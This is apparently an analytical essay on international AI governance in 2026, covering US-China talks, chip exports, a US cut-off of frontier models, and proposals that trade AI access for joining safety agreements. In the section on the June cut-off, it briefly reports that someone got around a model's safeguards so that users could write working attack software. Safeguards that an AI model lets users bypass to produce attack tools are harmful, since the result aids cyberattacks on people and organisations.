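Economic interest is the simplest explanation for the sale of H200 chips to China. A government concerned only with military rivalry would presumably allow no sales of advanced chips to China, although it might argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. Military rivalry better explains why the United States withholds Nvidia's best chips, since Nvidia loses sales as a result. But withholding them also helps American AI developers by weakening their Chinese competitors, so economic interest may favor both selling chips and withholding them.

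The return to talks in May 2026 is the clearest evidence that perceived danger makes the two countries more willing to negotiate. The new administration had shown little interest in continuing Biden's dialogue, but that changed within weeks of the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that caused alarm in both capitals, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries were already rivals, and their economic stakes did not shrink that spring. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Bessent had warned of AI attacks on American banks and that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities.

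Another explanation, from Chen, is that Trump wanted a diplomatic success before the midterm elections and would return to containing China afterwards. Events in November only partly support this. The United States tightened its chip controls within two weeks of the vote and organised the San Francisco Declaration. But it also continued the dialogue and reached the agreement on military decisions, when Trump no longer needed either for the elections.

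Fear of the same models has also led officials to opposite conclusions. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent defended cooperation with China but said that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He was mainly worried about cyberattacks, which a better model might help to stop. Someone who feared losing control of AI would have less reason to think that a faster American programme made the country safer. An alarming incident may therefore lead governments to negotiate without making them want a pause.

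The promise on military decisions may be only weak evidence that economic interest is now a bigger obstacle than military rivalry. If military rivalry were decisive, restraint in war should be harder to agree on than restraint in business, yet Trump accepted restraint in war and rejected it in business. However, the military promise covers only "major" actions and neither side can check it, so both armed forces may have given up very little.

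A better test would be a rule that made companies wait before selling new models to the public but let the armed forces use them in the meantime. The delay would reduce companies' revenue without weakening either country's defences. If the United States refused even with the military exemption, that would suggest economic interest, while accepting the delay only with the exemption would suggest rivalry.

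## Countries that depend on AI built elsewhere

Most governments cannot slow the development of leading AI models themselves, because no company in their country builds one. These dependent states would give up little under a limit on frontier training, yet few have passed binding rules for the companies that train AI. Many also worry about losing access to foreign models, which the United States briefly cut off in June 2026. Several proposals would use that worry to encourage countries to join a safety agreement, by offering members access to models or chips. A dependent state could gain more from the offer than it would give up by joining, but only if its government trusted the promise and could not easily get the technology elsewhere.

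### The cut-off in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, allowing users to write working attack software. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from American users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

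The government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners for Mythos, the more specialised model. Anthropic restored Fable abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes American policy on frontier models that summer as a series of restrictions and selective releases with few rules.

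When a country loses access to a leading model, its companies can become less productive than foreign competitors, and its defenders can lose a tool against hackers who may still have powerful AI. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July 2026, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, so a government also needs a data centre to use it. China could decide to withhold later models, and in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

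### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the European Union. Schwab and colleagues chose places that have some influence over how people use such models, but where no local company had trained one with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. France and Canada qualified because Mistral and Cohere fall below that threshold. The team also selected for a spread of regions and for languages they could read. To check that the sample was varied, they scored each jurisdiction on six measures, including its economy, defence and diplomacy. The scores range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

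The researchers looked for four kinds of rule in laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, leaving out defence and national security:

- assessing serious risks
- testing models or checking claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Only the EU has binding rules in all four areas. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. The study's abstract counts only the EU's. Most of the 136 allow organisations to do their own testing.

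Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require the companies to change them. Existing prohibitions are a poor starting point for a treaty on dangerous capabilities, because they restrict uses of AI nearly four times as often as they restrict capabilities.

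These results suggest that governments avoid rules even when the burden would fall on foreign companies. A duty to test frontier models would apply almost entirely to American and Chinese companies, yet outside the EU only South Korea requires developers to test them. Expected gains from AI don't explain the pattern either. South Korea and Switzerland are both among the likely winners in the OECD and Harvard simulation, but Switzerland has no rules on testing general-purpose AI. Kenya and Nigeria expect smaller gains and have drafted some of the most demanding duties for developers, though neither has passed its bill. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and has none of the four kinds of rule.

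One reason for caution is that a dependent state may still want to build its own AI industry. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada avoided broad regulation partly because it wanted to commercialise AI. Another reason is that dependent states have weak bargaining power. Anton Leicht, a critic they discuss, argues that the United States will not accept international limits on its developers, so other countries should focus on how people use AI. A government that agreed with him might fear frontier models and still see no point in passing a law against them. The sample was also not random, so the percentages may not hold for all dependent states.

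### Whether dependence favours an agreement

A dependent state has good reasons to want international rules. It faces many of the dangers of frontier models but has no control over how developers train them, and it has no profits from model sales to protect. An agreement could also reduce the risk that the supplier will cut off its access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to ask for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. The US government could easily refuse one small country, but might find it harder to refuse many that negotiated together.

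The events of 2026 are consistent with this argument. Three months after the cut-off, 20 governments without a frontier developer signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. But the hacking incidents that began in July could explain the timing just as well.

Dependence could instead make a government keep quiet. The United States restored access to Mythos for trusted partners first, so a government that criticised American policy might fear having to wait longer for access. Woodward and Rogoyski expect suppliers to use access to models to reward countries that side with them.

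A government might also try to build its own models, and would then oppose a treaty that stopped it from doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny access to it in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though much of Europe was allied with the United States.

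Few countries could build their own frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs between $3 billion and $5 billion, and its owner must keep replacing the chips. In an index published in April 2026, about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

More modest kinds of independence are affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a data centre able to run open models for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million. A treaty that limited only frontier AI would allow both, so a government that wanted no more than this could prepare for another cut-off and still support the treaty.

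### The terms the United Arab Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has openly chosen to rely on the United States. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says on the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In May 2025 the two governments announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt data centre site in Abu Dhabi, which would be one of the largest in the world.

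The United States had at one point planned to let the UAE buy about 100,000 advanced chips a year and later raised the limit to as many as 500,000, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). In July 2026 it also gave the UAE a more favourable export status. In return, the UAE accepted several conditions:

- It will build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, according to the White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.
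- It will bring its national security rules closer to American ones and stop anyone diverting American technology.
- Emirati organisations that buy the technology will undergo regular audits and outside checks, with both governments overseeing them. The ambassador set this out in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*.
- It will limit cooperation with China, its largest trading partner, as Woodward and Rogoyski report.

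G42, an Emirati AI company, is also testing a system that shows American partners in real time how the company uses their chips. An American official described the arrangement as voluntary.

These terms are stronger evidence than a signature, because the UAE has given up money, secrecy and some freedom to work with China. They show that a government may accept intrusive inspection if access is valuable enough. However, the inspections are meant to keep chips away from unauthorised users, and the published terms do not limit how capable a model the UAE may train. A safety agreement could use similar monitoring for a different purpose. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that the American deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia could become prototypes for other deals. But few countries could offer as much as the UAE, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since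 early 2024.

Some American officials thought the bargain gave the United States too little in return for the higher chip limit, or that its security conditions lacked detail. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had said earlier that American cloud companies would own and operate the vast majority of the chips.

Even this agreement could not guarantee access to AI models. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that in March 2026 American officials called their commitments "ironclad", including continued access to chips if the UAE kept to the security rules. Less than three months later, Anthropic had to switch off its two models everywhere. This did not break the American promise, which covered only chips, but an Emirati company that relied on Fable lost access just as a French one did.

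The UAE has, however, spoken publicly about AI safety. It signed the Call for Control in September 2026, two months after its export status improved. The United States still included the UAE in the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains in November.

### France, India and Kenya

France has reacted to dependence very differently. After the June cut-off, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. France has pressed for international rules and for European suppliers. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of which would fund four or five computing centres with about 100,000 processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe would still import the processors, and that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. France would benefit from an agreement that guaranteed access to American models. But unlike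 most dependent states, it has its own developer, Mistral, which gives it a reason to resist strict limits.

India has concentrated on using AI widely. Its government supports models such as Sarvam, which works in Indian languages and is used in health care and education. Its voluntary AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 call for human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own. India signed neither of the autumn's safety texts, though it joined the San Francisco Declaration. Its large exports of IT services give it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the United States, which supplies the best models. Rivalry with China would also explain why India moved closer to the United States, so economic interest is only one possible motive.

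Kenya asked for both regulation and access when it signed the Call for Control. Its AI bill would make developers assess the risks of their models and have a regulator approve independent auditors. Kenya is also using its geothermal power to attract foreign investors in data centres. A strict national law might discourage them, which could be one reason for Kenya to prefer international rules that also apply to its competitors.

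There is less evidence about the poorest countries, and none of the twenty jurisdictions in the study is low-income. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, which required little of it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, calculated that moderate use of a leading model by software developers cost about $18 a month, which was 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia and 9 per cent in India. Prices have fallen steeply since then, but about a third of the world's people still lack reliable internet access. A low-income country might therefore ask for power lines and data connections before asking for a frontier model.

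### Proposals that offer access in return for joining

Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefit that leading countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and training; access to finished models; and money from AI companies' profits or taxes. A leading country could make any of them conditional on joining a safety agreement. Sharing money would work much like the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries.

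"Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, combines these ideas. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, members of a coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and try to stop dangerous models from spreading. They would receive benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". The name recalls Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered civil nuclear technology to other countries.

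Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify whether each country supervises AI properly. Members could refuse imports made with AI in uncertified countries and stop selling those countries chips. A country would then have a commercial reason to seek certification even if it cared little about safety.

The most restrictive proposal is the draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues. Its first article would let only members own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would have to declare all their larger groups of chips within 120 days and get approval before moving any. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each council member could veto changes to the technical rules.

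Joining the treaty would restrict a dependent state more than it might expect. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations. Sixteen Nvidia H100 processors could perform that many operations in about a week, so a government training a model in its own language might need permission from Washington and Beijing. If the government wanted its own model because it distrusted foreign suppliers, the treaty would increase the dependence it was trying to reduce.

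### A country decides whether to join

Suppose an agreement promises a dependent state full access to foreign AI, and staying out means only limited access. Full access would make the country's output 1 per cent higher after ten years, roughly what the IMF's simulation suggests for poorer countries whose access to AI would otherwise be halved. The other numbers are invented. Inspections and lost opportunities cost members 0.3 per cent of output. If the suppliers break their promise, the country loses a further 0.5 per cent because it has stopped preparing alternatives.

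Let *q* be the chance that the suppliers keep their promise. The country should join if:

*q* × gain from access − (1 − *q*) × loss from a broken promise > cost of membership

Rearranged, this becomes:

*q* > (cost + loss) ÷ (gain + loss)

With these numbers, *q* must be above 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 53 per cent. The answer changes a great deal with the country's alternatives:

| | Gain from access | Loss from a broken promise | Join if the chance of a kept promise is above |
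|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get limited access | 1.0% | 0.5% | 53% |
| Outsiders have good open models | 0.4% | 0.5% | 89% |
| Outsiders get nearly full access | 0.2% | 0.5% | Never join |
| Limited access outside, but members keep a fallback | 1.0% | 0% | 30% |

Better open models give countries less to gain from joining an agreement that promises access to AI. If the technology reaches almost everyone through the market, no promise of access can outweigh the drawbacks of membership. Letting members keep their own data centres and downloaded models makes the offer more attractive, because a broken promise would then do them less harm.

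The example leaves out the safety benefit of joining, because a small country's membership hardly changes the risk of a catastrophe. A government that thought its decision would set a precedent for its neighbours might still include some safety benefit.

### Whether countries would trust the offer

A threshold of 53 per cent may be hard to reach. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, as Dennis and colleagues point out, so a poor country has reason to doubt promises of long-term payments. Since the June cut-off, it has also had reason to doubt promises about models.

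*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several remedies. Countries could carry out an agreement in small steps that either side can reverse, put it in a formal treaty, or let an international body check compliance. The supplier could also provide a deposit of something valuable, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. If the deposit covered the whole 0.5 per cent loss in the example, the threshold would drop from 53 to 30 per cent, as it does for a country with a fallback.

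These remedies might fail when they are most needed. If very advanced AI made one country far richer and stronger than all others, that country could break its promises and ignore the penalties. Other governments that expected this might refuse to give up their own programmes, whatever they were offered in return, even if the leading country intended to keep its promises.

### Whether the offer would be coercive

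An offer of access is worth more when being outside the agreement is worse, so it can be hard to distinguish from a threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to lift the restriction for countries that join. In the example, this would move a country from the third row of the table to the first. Joining would become worthwhile, but the country would be worse off than before the restriction. Pakistan raised a similar concern when it told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not be used to deny technology.

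Supporters of a strict treaty can answer that outsiders with unsupervised chips would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would deny them the chips mainly because one secret project could defeat the whole agreement. A government outside the treaty might still suspect a commercial motive, especially if American or Chinese companies sold the approved alternatives. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem by letting non-members trade normally if they obeyed its rules. An AI agreement could do the same for countries that allowed inspections. This would suit Taiwan, which already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

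Agreements that countries join under pressure may also be fragile. A government that joined only to get chips would have less reason to stay once it could buy them from somebody else.

### Whether shared technology would speed up the race

Sharing AI could reduce a country's incentive to race, because a country that expects to benefit from a rival's technology loses less by coming second. But Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing can also bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders to make racing worthwhile. The added competition could lead developers to spend less time on safety.

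This risk depends heavily on what the leaders share, because chips and training methods can help a country build frontier models of its own. The planned 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi could power around 30 clusters of 100,000 processors, each of which needs between 130 and 180 megawatts. American ownership of most of the chips reduces the danger that the UAE will become a third producer state, but only while the American companies remain in control.

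Access to a finished model over the internet is safer because the supplier can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and offer an older or more specialised model. But the supplier can also end the service at any time, which is what a dependent state fears. The benefits least likely to speed up the AI race are therefore often the hardest for a supplier to credibly promise to keep providing. Paying for electricity grids and internet connections avoids much of this trade-off, because a supplier cannot switch off a power line it has already built, and the line does little to help anyone train a frontier model.

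Side payments of this size would mostly attract countries that train no frontier models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the payments would probably not persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because China would fear ending up with little while the United States controlled a powerful technology. The United States might have to share some control over its most advanced models to persuade China.
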